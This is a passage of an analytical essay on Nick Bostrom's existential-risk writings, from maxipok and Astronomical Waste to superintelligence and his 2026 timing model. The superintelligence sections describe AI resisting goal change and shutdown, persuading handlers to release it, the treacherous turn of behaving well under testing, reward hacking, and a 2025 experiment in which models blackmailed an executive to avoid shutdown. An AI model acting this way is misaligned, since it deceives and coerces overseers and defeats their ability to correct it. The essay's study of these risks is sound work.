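Suppose technology stops advancing for ever, while people go on living free and contented lives. Bostrom calls this kind of crunch "technological arrest". He accepts that without technology we would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster, since failing to develop it would itself be one. Yet his grid implies that this outcome is not a disaster. It classes an outcome that leaves people alive as terminal only if it radically reduces their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to, and these people aspire to nothing more. To call their condition a disaster, we have to believe that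 they are missing something precious that they cannot appreciate, as Bostrom argues in *Transhumanist Values*.

A good future that comes late raises a different difficulty. Suppose humanity passes smoothly into a splendid posthuman world eighty years from now, when almost everyone now alive has died, including many who would have very much liked to be there. If a desirable future has to include these people, Bostrom says, this transition is a shriek, and the 150,000 deaths each day are part of a possible existential disaster already under way. He leaves open whether it does have to include them, calling this "a profound axiological problem" (a problem about what is valuable), so the same slow, safe path may count as a success or a catastrophe.

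### The ranking and the 25 per cent

Bostrom ranks eleven kinds of bang roughly by probability, though he offers the order mainly as a basis for discussion. The deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first. Someone might release microscopic robots that copy themselves and feed on organic matter, and he expects such robots to be easier to build than a defence against them. Nuclear war is second, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and its operators shut it down is third. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, ahead of an engineered virus, and asteroids are tenth. Flawed superintelligence also appears among the shrieks, since a machine with the wrong goals might take over without ending intelligent life.

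Bostrom thinks it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate may be considerably higher. He gives no time limit. The figure covers all four classes, so it is not an estimate of extinction alone.

Bostrom offers little evidence for the 25 per cent figure, which he calls his subjective opinion. He says that one could assign a probability to each scenario and add them up, but he does not do so. The indirect evidence he considers does not yield a figure either. We see no sign of alien civilisations, perhaps because most destroy themselves, but he concedes that the explanation may equally be an improbable step in our evolutionary past. He discusses the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that few people will come after us, and concludes that it probably does not apply. Our past survival is little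 reassurance, since only survivors are around to observe it. He says that even a 1 per cent risk would deserve serious attention.

### Maxipok and the order of inventions

Bostrom draws a rule of thumb from this, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. We can never reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst possible result of every action is extinction. Under maximin, we should therefore choose whatever we would enjoy most if extinction were near. Maxipok depends on probabilities, so it gives us a reason to make extinction less likely.

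Whether maxipok favours caution depends on what counts as a disaster, a problem that Bostrom left open. If a posthuman world that arrives after our deaths counts as one, an eighty-year delay leaves no chance of an okay outcome, and following the rule means hurrying at almost any risk.

His main policy proposal is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. He doubts that any ban on a commercially valuable technology could prevent every violation, and a single violation involving self-replicating robots might be fatal. But governments can still influence the order in which inventions arrive, for example by promoting vaccines ahead of biological weapons, or defences against nanotechnology before many powers can attack with it. He also wanted superintelligence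 early, because it might help with other dangers. The policy suits a transhumanist, who would see giving up advanced technology altogether as a disaster in itself.

He also wants countries to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a state that develops dangerous nanotechnology without adequate regulation, even if that state hasn't attacked anyone. His example assumes that doing nothing would very probably destroy humanity. Real governments would have only disputed estimates of the risk, and he later warned that speculative fears could serve as an excuse for aggression.

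### *Astronomical Waste*

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated what future generations might lose. His argument has six steps:

1. Stars are burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people.
2. Our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10¹³ stars. Computers around each might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support some 10³⁸ lives per century.
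3. Those lives would be worth living.
4. The value of lives adds up, and does not shrink because they are far in the future.
5. Delay in colonising the supercluster is therefore enormously costly.
6. But we can realistically affect the delay only by years or decades, whereas galaxies last for billions of years. Whether colonisation happens matters far more than when.

Bostrom's arithmetic is sound, though he rounds generously. A loss of 10³⁸ lives a century is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which he gives as about 10²⁹. His estimate of computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript, but his argument does not depend on it. With no digital minds and ten billion biological people around an average star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second. The fourth step is more open to objection, although he says that a moderate discount on the future would not change the result.

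The first five steps seem to recommend developing technology as fast as possible. The last step turns this into an argument for safety, and Bostrom tells utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He writes that cutting this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

This reasoning rests on the impersonal view. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad for the people it kills but is no loss to people who would never have been born. If nobody alive today will live to enjoy the colonised universe, sudden extinction would mean that six billion people lose an average of perhaps forty years of life each. Bostrom compares this loss with world poverty and disease, and concludes that preventing extinction would be very important but not overriding. However, he thinks there is at least a 1 per cent chance of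 breakthroughs that would keep some present people alive long enough to enjoy that future. They might gain billions of years of life, so the person-affecting utilitarian must care about reaching it quickly as well as safely.

An example shows how much the two views differ. Suppose that delaying posthuman technology by eighty years would cut existential risk by one percentage point, but that the technology, if it arrived now, would save everyone alive from ageing and disease.

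On the impersonal view, if the future would last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point gains an expected ten million years. The delay loses eighty years, so the safer course is better by a factor of about 125,000.

On the person-affecting view, cutting the risk by one percentage point saves 60 million of six billion people in expectation. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 4.4 billion people die during the delay, more than seventy for each one saved. Some of them would be born after the delay began, but nearly everyone alive at the start would die too. The cut in risk would justify a delay of only 400 days.

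The second result depends heavily on the assumption that the technology would cure ageing. If it would come too late for anyone now alive, they lose nothing comparable by waiting, and both views favour the safer course. The transhumanist hope of a much longer life gives existing people their strong reason to hurry.

### From posthumanity to technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) limited maxipok to cases where we act from "impersonal concern" for humankind. This removes the ambiguity over haste but sets aside the person-affecting view. He also redefined the four classes of existential risk in terms of "technological maturity" rather than posthumanity. Technological maturity means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

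| 2002 | 2013 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction before technological maturity | Extinction need not be sudden |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity | Maturity replaces posthumanity |
| Shriek | Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way | Includes good beginnings that are bound to decay |
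| Whimper | Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | Hostile aliens, or whoever runs our simulation, become the main danger |

The new wording lets Bostrom define extinction and stagnation without a value judgement, though he acknowledges that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination require one. A mature civilisation also need not use all its powers, so it could have the means to enhance its members but leave them as they are.

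But such a civilisation might then fall into the class of flawed realisation, for failing to put its technology to good use. Bostrom regards stagnation as a great loss because mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of extremely long and fulfilling lives. By "humanity" he means intelligent life from Earth, whatever its species, so he does not count the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by better successors as extinction. He says that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature may itself be an existential catastrophe. His definitions of the classes no longer include the transhumanist premise, but he still needs it to explain why some of them are so bad.

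### Whose potential?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object to building one contested ideal into the study of existential risk, which concerns everyone. They call Bostrom's framework the "techno-utopian approach" and say that it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the aim of maximising the sum of well-being) and a strong form of longtermism. Their best example is close to the contented stagnation described above. Under Bostrom's framework, a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress counts as an existential disaster, as does an early nuclear extinction, and they doubt that many people would group the two together. Cremer was at Bostrom's own Future of Humanity Institute when the pair posted the first version in December 2021.

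Beard and Torres likewise trace Bostrom's approach to utilitarianism and transhumanism. The transhumanist part is there from the start, but the utilitarian part is clearest in 2003, because the 2002 paper contains no count of future lives. Beard and Torres suggest that people who were excited about new technologies in the late 1990s gradually came to see the dangers of those technologies, which fits the dates of Bostrom's work.

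The most persuasive reply is that we do not have to agree on an ideal. Bostrom argues that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, so we should preserve and improve our ability to find out and to act on what we learn. Extinction or a permanent tyranny would end that ability. He adds that other moral outlooks also condemn existential catastrophe, such as the philosopher Robert Adams's view that we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project.

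Toby Ord makes a similar proposal. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and wants humanity to reach safety before deciding what that potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that we cannot identify threats to our potential without some idea of what it is, and that keeping options open matters only if the options are good. They credit Bostrom with being more transparent about his values than Ord, but would rather separate research on extinction from debates about the ideal society.

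The moral uncertainty argument for keeping options open works well against extinction but less well against contented stagnation, where people keep most of what they value and lose the chance of something better. That loss may be serious, but the argument gives no reason to think it nearly as bad as everyone dying.

Maxipok also leaves out differences among acceptable futures. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by the research group Forethought, gives the example of a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero but make the whole future 5 per cent worse by reducing diversity and freedom. If a good future is worth 100, the government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, but under maxipok it is still the better choice because it raises the chance of survival.

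In a passage the paper quotes, Bostrom defends the concept by saying that it works best if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that many sufficiently good civilisations might converge on the best path. The paper's counterexample is an immortal dictator, who might never learn what is good or might not care. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the argument, suggests that most arrangements that are both harmful and permanent would leave less than a tenth of the possible value and so count as existential catastrophes. If so, maxipok remains a useful guide, but we would have to judge how good each future was before applying it, which removes much of the simplicity that made it appealing.

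### What is one safer century worth?

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the impersonal view for the sake of argument but disputes the calculations. In 2013 Bostrom considered a modest future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, replies that humanity faces the risk again in every century. If the risk per century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For humanity to have even one chance in a hundred million of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, *r* must fall to about two in a million, whereas many estimates for this century are between 15 and 20 per cent. Bostrom's tiny reduction in total risk therefore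 requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century, including in centuries that we can barely influence.

If the risk stays at 20 per cent per century, a humanity that survives this century can expect only about four more. Reducing this century's risk alone by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth around fifty lives, not a hundred million. Oddly, surviving this century is worth less if we think later centuries will be more dangerous.

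In May 2025, Mathers (2025) was still asking whether anyone had answered Thorstad, in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied to Thorstad that December in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The strongest reply is that the danger may not last. If surviving this century has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making humanity permanently safe, the same tiny cut in risk is still worth about 100,000 lives in Bostrom's modest future, and vastly more if people settle other stars. This is a good reply for anyone willing to let small probabilities of huge benefits decide what to do, but many people are unwilling to do that.

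The argument also requires some reason to expect lasting safety, and Bostrom offers three. A civilisation spread over many planets could survive the loss of one, it would have few dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent minds could help it foresee trouble. All three depend on humanity reaching technological maturity, so someone who doubts that it will has less reason to believe that surviving this century is worth as much as he says.

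## Superintelligence: why it is dangerous, and how soon it should come

Bostrom hoped that superintelligent minds would help to keep humanity safe, but he also ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways the world might suddenly end. He had been writing about such minds since 1997. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", from scientific research to social skills. The Transhumanist FAQ has nearly the same definition, and by 2003 he had strengthened "much smarter than" to "vastly outperforms".

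Deep Blue does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. A company or the scientific community does not qualify either, because it isn't a single intellect. The definition leaves open what the superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious, so an upload could qualify. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom called an upload on a fast computer "weakly superintelligent", since it would think like the original person but much faster, and he expected that its makers might then improve its design. Some posthumans would therefore be superintelligences, and the dangers could come from enhanced people as well as from machines.

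### The forecast

The 1998 paper outlines a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Bostrom multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the number of connections per neuron and the rate of their signals, and concluded that matching a brain would take at most about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had reached a figure a thousand times lower by scaling up from the retina. If computers kept doubling in speed every twelve to eighteen months, the fastest would pass Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom made what he called "a wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic learning methods well enough to copy them.

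He was right about the hardware but wrong about the software. An IBM machine had passed the lower figure by 2005, and supercomputers passed the higher one in 2018. But he doubted that backpropagation, the usual method of training artificial neural networks, would work well on more than a few thousand neurons, so he looked to neuroscience for a better method. Developers now use backpropagation to train the leading AI models, on networks far larger than that.

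In 2008 Bostrom added that he had only meant to present one side of the case, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 per cent. That date looks much less bold now. "It's all happening now," he said of AI progress in 2025 (Al-Sibai, 2025, *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*). In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, estimated that, unless developers slow down, there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). One expert's estimate is weak evidence, but Bostrom's forecast may turn out to have been too cautious.

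The 1998 paper also contains an early version of the worry. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, through an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good had described. He thought people would probably build superintelligence even if they could not be sure it would never harm them, because the profits and military advantages would be too great to resist.

### From the calculator to the paperclips

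In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagined asking a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. The machine turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. It has no malice. Its makers wanted the answer as a means to other things, but they made it the machine's final goal.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom introduced the now-famous example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom explains that an agent would usually resist such a change because it judges its options by its current goals, and adopting different ones would make those less likely to be achieved. A machine designed to really care about us would therefore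 want to keep caring, but if the designers give it the wrong goal, they may be unable to correct the mistake. Confining the machine to an isolated computer might not help, since it could persuade its handlers to let it out.

Bostrom's solution was to make the machine's top goal philanthropic. The designers would not have to define this goal perfectly, because they could ask the machine to work out what they meant. This is sensible, but it only helps if the machine already has the goal of finding out what they meant, and giving it that goal is the hard part of the problem.

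In a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom replaced the examples with two general theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could therefore understand that people think paperclips trivial and still go on making them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, thinking better and acquiring resources. A paperclip maker with no fear of death could still resist being switched off because it saw that there would be fewer paperclips without it.

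### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Neither thesis implies a catastrophe, because a machine with bad goals may be too weak to do much damage. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom therefore added an account of how a machine might become strong. He treats the speed of its improvement as the effort going into it divided by the difficulty of making further progress. Once the machine does most of the work of improving itself, every improvement increases the effort, and its intelligence can explode unless the difficulty rises just as fast. The argument of the book then runs roughly as follows:

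1. A machine may go from human level to superintelligence so fast that no rival project can catch up.
2. This lead could give it a decisive strategic advantage, enough to take control of the world.
3. We cannot assume that it will share our values, and a simple, worthless goal is easier to build into a machine than a good one.
4. Almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and remove threats. Human beings may get in its way, and we are made of matter it could use.
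5. Unless its makers have solved the problem of controlling it, the default outcome is therefore an existential catastrophe.

Testing the machine before release may not help, because of what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. An unfriendly machine has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so that people will trust it and release it.

Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, all admired Bostrom's work. Others thought that clever people had talked themselves into a panic. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk at a web conference in Zagreb, begins with the fear that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could dismiss that fear because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions. Nobody has comparable laws of intelligence, so Bostrom's claim about explosive improvement rests on analogy and guesswork, though the same ignorance makes it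 hard to rule out such an explosion.

A more damaging objection is that the orthogonality thesis covers which minds are possible, while the argument depends on which minds developers are likely to build. Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward them for behaviour that people approve of, rather than picking goals at random. Such a model understands an ordinary request much better than the machine that dismantled the solar system, and it may well pick up ordinary human values in training.

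The best reply is that a model can know exactly what we want and still have learned to pursue something else, because training rewards whatever scores well, which is not always what the trainers wanted. Models can learn to exploit errors in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. Patel reports that Christiano thinks better scoring will control this for the next few generations of models, but that no current approach has better than even odds of letting us control a superintelligence.

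Experiments give some support to the claim about self-preservation. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. When the models learned that an executive planned to shut them down, many threatened to reveal his affair. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few alternatives, so the results don't show how often models behave like this in ordinary use. They do show that a model can resort to blackmail without anyone training it to value its own survival. One of Anthropic's own models also blackmailed much more often when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was a test, which is worryingly similar to the treacherous turn. The experiments don't show whether a machine could improve explosively or take over the world. Without those premises, the argument gives reason to expect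 accidents and crimes rather than the end of humanity.

### Reasons to hurry

Although Bostrom thinks superintelligence is dangerous, he has never quite thought it obvious that we should delay it. In *Transhumanist Values* he wanted the technology for becoming posthuman to arrive "as soon as possible, preferably within our lifetime", because 150,000 people were dying every day without it. Superintelligence could supply that technology. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the paper with the paperclip example, he also wrote that superintelligence could end ageing and disease and let people upload their minds.

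His other reason for haste is safety. Suppose that advanced nanotechnology has a 10 per cent chance of destroying us and superintelligence a 20 per cent chance, and that a friendly superintelligence would protect us from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, we have to survive both, and the total risk is 28 per cent. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. The main exception Bostrom allowed in 2002 was that it might be better to have nanotechnology first if uploading is the safest route to superintelligence, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

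The calculation assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If hurrying raised its risk from 20 to 30 per cent, we would do better to face nanotechnology first. Bostrom nevertheless ended his 2003 paper by concluding that the overall risk seems lowest if we build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He did not explain what to do if taking care causes delay. On his website he now describes the paper as an argument for solving the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals we intend) before anyone creates superintelligence. This fairly describes most of the paper, but not its last sentence.

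By 2014 Bostrom clearly put caution ahead of speed. *Superintelligence* makes solving the control problem in time the main task, which fits the conclusion of *Astronomical Waste*. But he also observes in the book that the person-affecting view favours faster progress, since people alive today will miss the benefits if progress is slow. Twelve years later he devoted a whole paper to that observation.

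### The operation

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in 2025 that governments should ban advanced AI worldwide, because if anyone builds it, everyone dies. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it; about 170,000 people now die each day. He rejects the popular comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who must choose between a dangerous operation and dying of the disease.

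His simplest model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

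(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. Only someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares would refuse the operation on these terms.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today. Risk aversion affects the threshold less. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to double their remaining years or die at once, so later years presumably count for less than earlier ones. To account for this, he uses a typical measure from health economics, in which a life of *L* years is worth *L* to the power 0.74. In the simple model, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent, because the possible gain in years is so large.

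Few people think that the real choice is between now and never. The next model lets us wait while safety research reduces the risk, and the best delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln [*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, it gives these results:

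| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. About 2.5 per cent of people die during a year's delay, though if the risk is 50 per cent, half of them would have died in the launch anyway. If research removes only half a percentage point of risk that year, waiting kills more people than it saves. If research removes nine-tenths of the risk every year, waiting is well worth it at first, but after two years there is hardly any risk left to remove. The best launch date in the model is much later at intermediate rates, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes years. If the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, however,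 the best choice in the model is never to launch.

Other assumptions move the date without changing this pattern. People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because they give less weight to the extra centuries, unless life after the launch would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin. Giving priority to the worst off usually brings the date forward, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

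### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress steadily. Until someone builds a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can examine it directly under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them. He expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months and fairly rapid progress for about another year, by which time researchers will have solved the easy problems. A month's delay once such a system exists therefore improves safety much more than a month's delay today.

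Bostrom summarizes the practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to pause, typically for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. In some of his scenarios, even speeding up the first stage is worthwhile because the productive period then starts sooner. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

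Bostrom is wary of pauses that come too early or go on too long. A pause might push research into secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance explosively once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and an early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to accept a later one. He lists fourteen such dangers but gives no probabilities for them, so we can't judge from the list whether a pause would do more harm than good. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause and use up its lead on extra precautions, since such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends when a competitor catches up.

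This advice assumes that a developer can pause safely. Christiano wants the companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues in the interview with Patel, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. The developer would have lost its lead, and with it the chance to pause as Bostrom advises, when a pause was most valuable.

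Bostrom's earlier work raises a further difficulty for his 2026 model. One version of the model includes safety tests, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 per cent of the time, so the tests tend to expose dangerous systems. But when he described the treacherous turn in 2014, Bostrom warned that tests might not do this, because a system clever enough to recognise a test has a reason to pass it. If he was right, the months after the capability arrives could produce false confidence instead of rapid progress in safety, and the case for reaching that stage quickly would be much weaker.

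### Whose operation?

Whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's life, including the lives of people who would rather wait, whereas a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only his own. Bostrom recognises that a healthy young person can wait longer than someone who is dying. He adds that many old people would accept some delay for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want to hurry for the sake of their parents. But he adds up these interests to find the best date for the population as a whole, and a doctor may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the average patient would benefit.

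Bostrom's calculation also omits future generations, because he limits the paper to the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal view for later work. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best launch time under his formula still carries nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone. On the impersonal view in his *Astronomical Waste*, reducing that risk would justify a vastly longer delay. Anyone who gives the unborn even a small fraction of the weight they have in that essay will want to wait much longer than nine years.

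Even for people now alive, the reason to hurry superintelligence is mostly that they are ageing. Bostrom imagines that we became confident that medicine would, without help from superintelligence, cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Most of us could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and fewer people would die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than would now die during a ten-year wait. By his figures, a transhumanist who wants superintelligence to be safe therefore has a good reason to work on ageing first.
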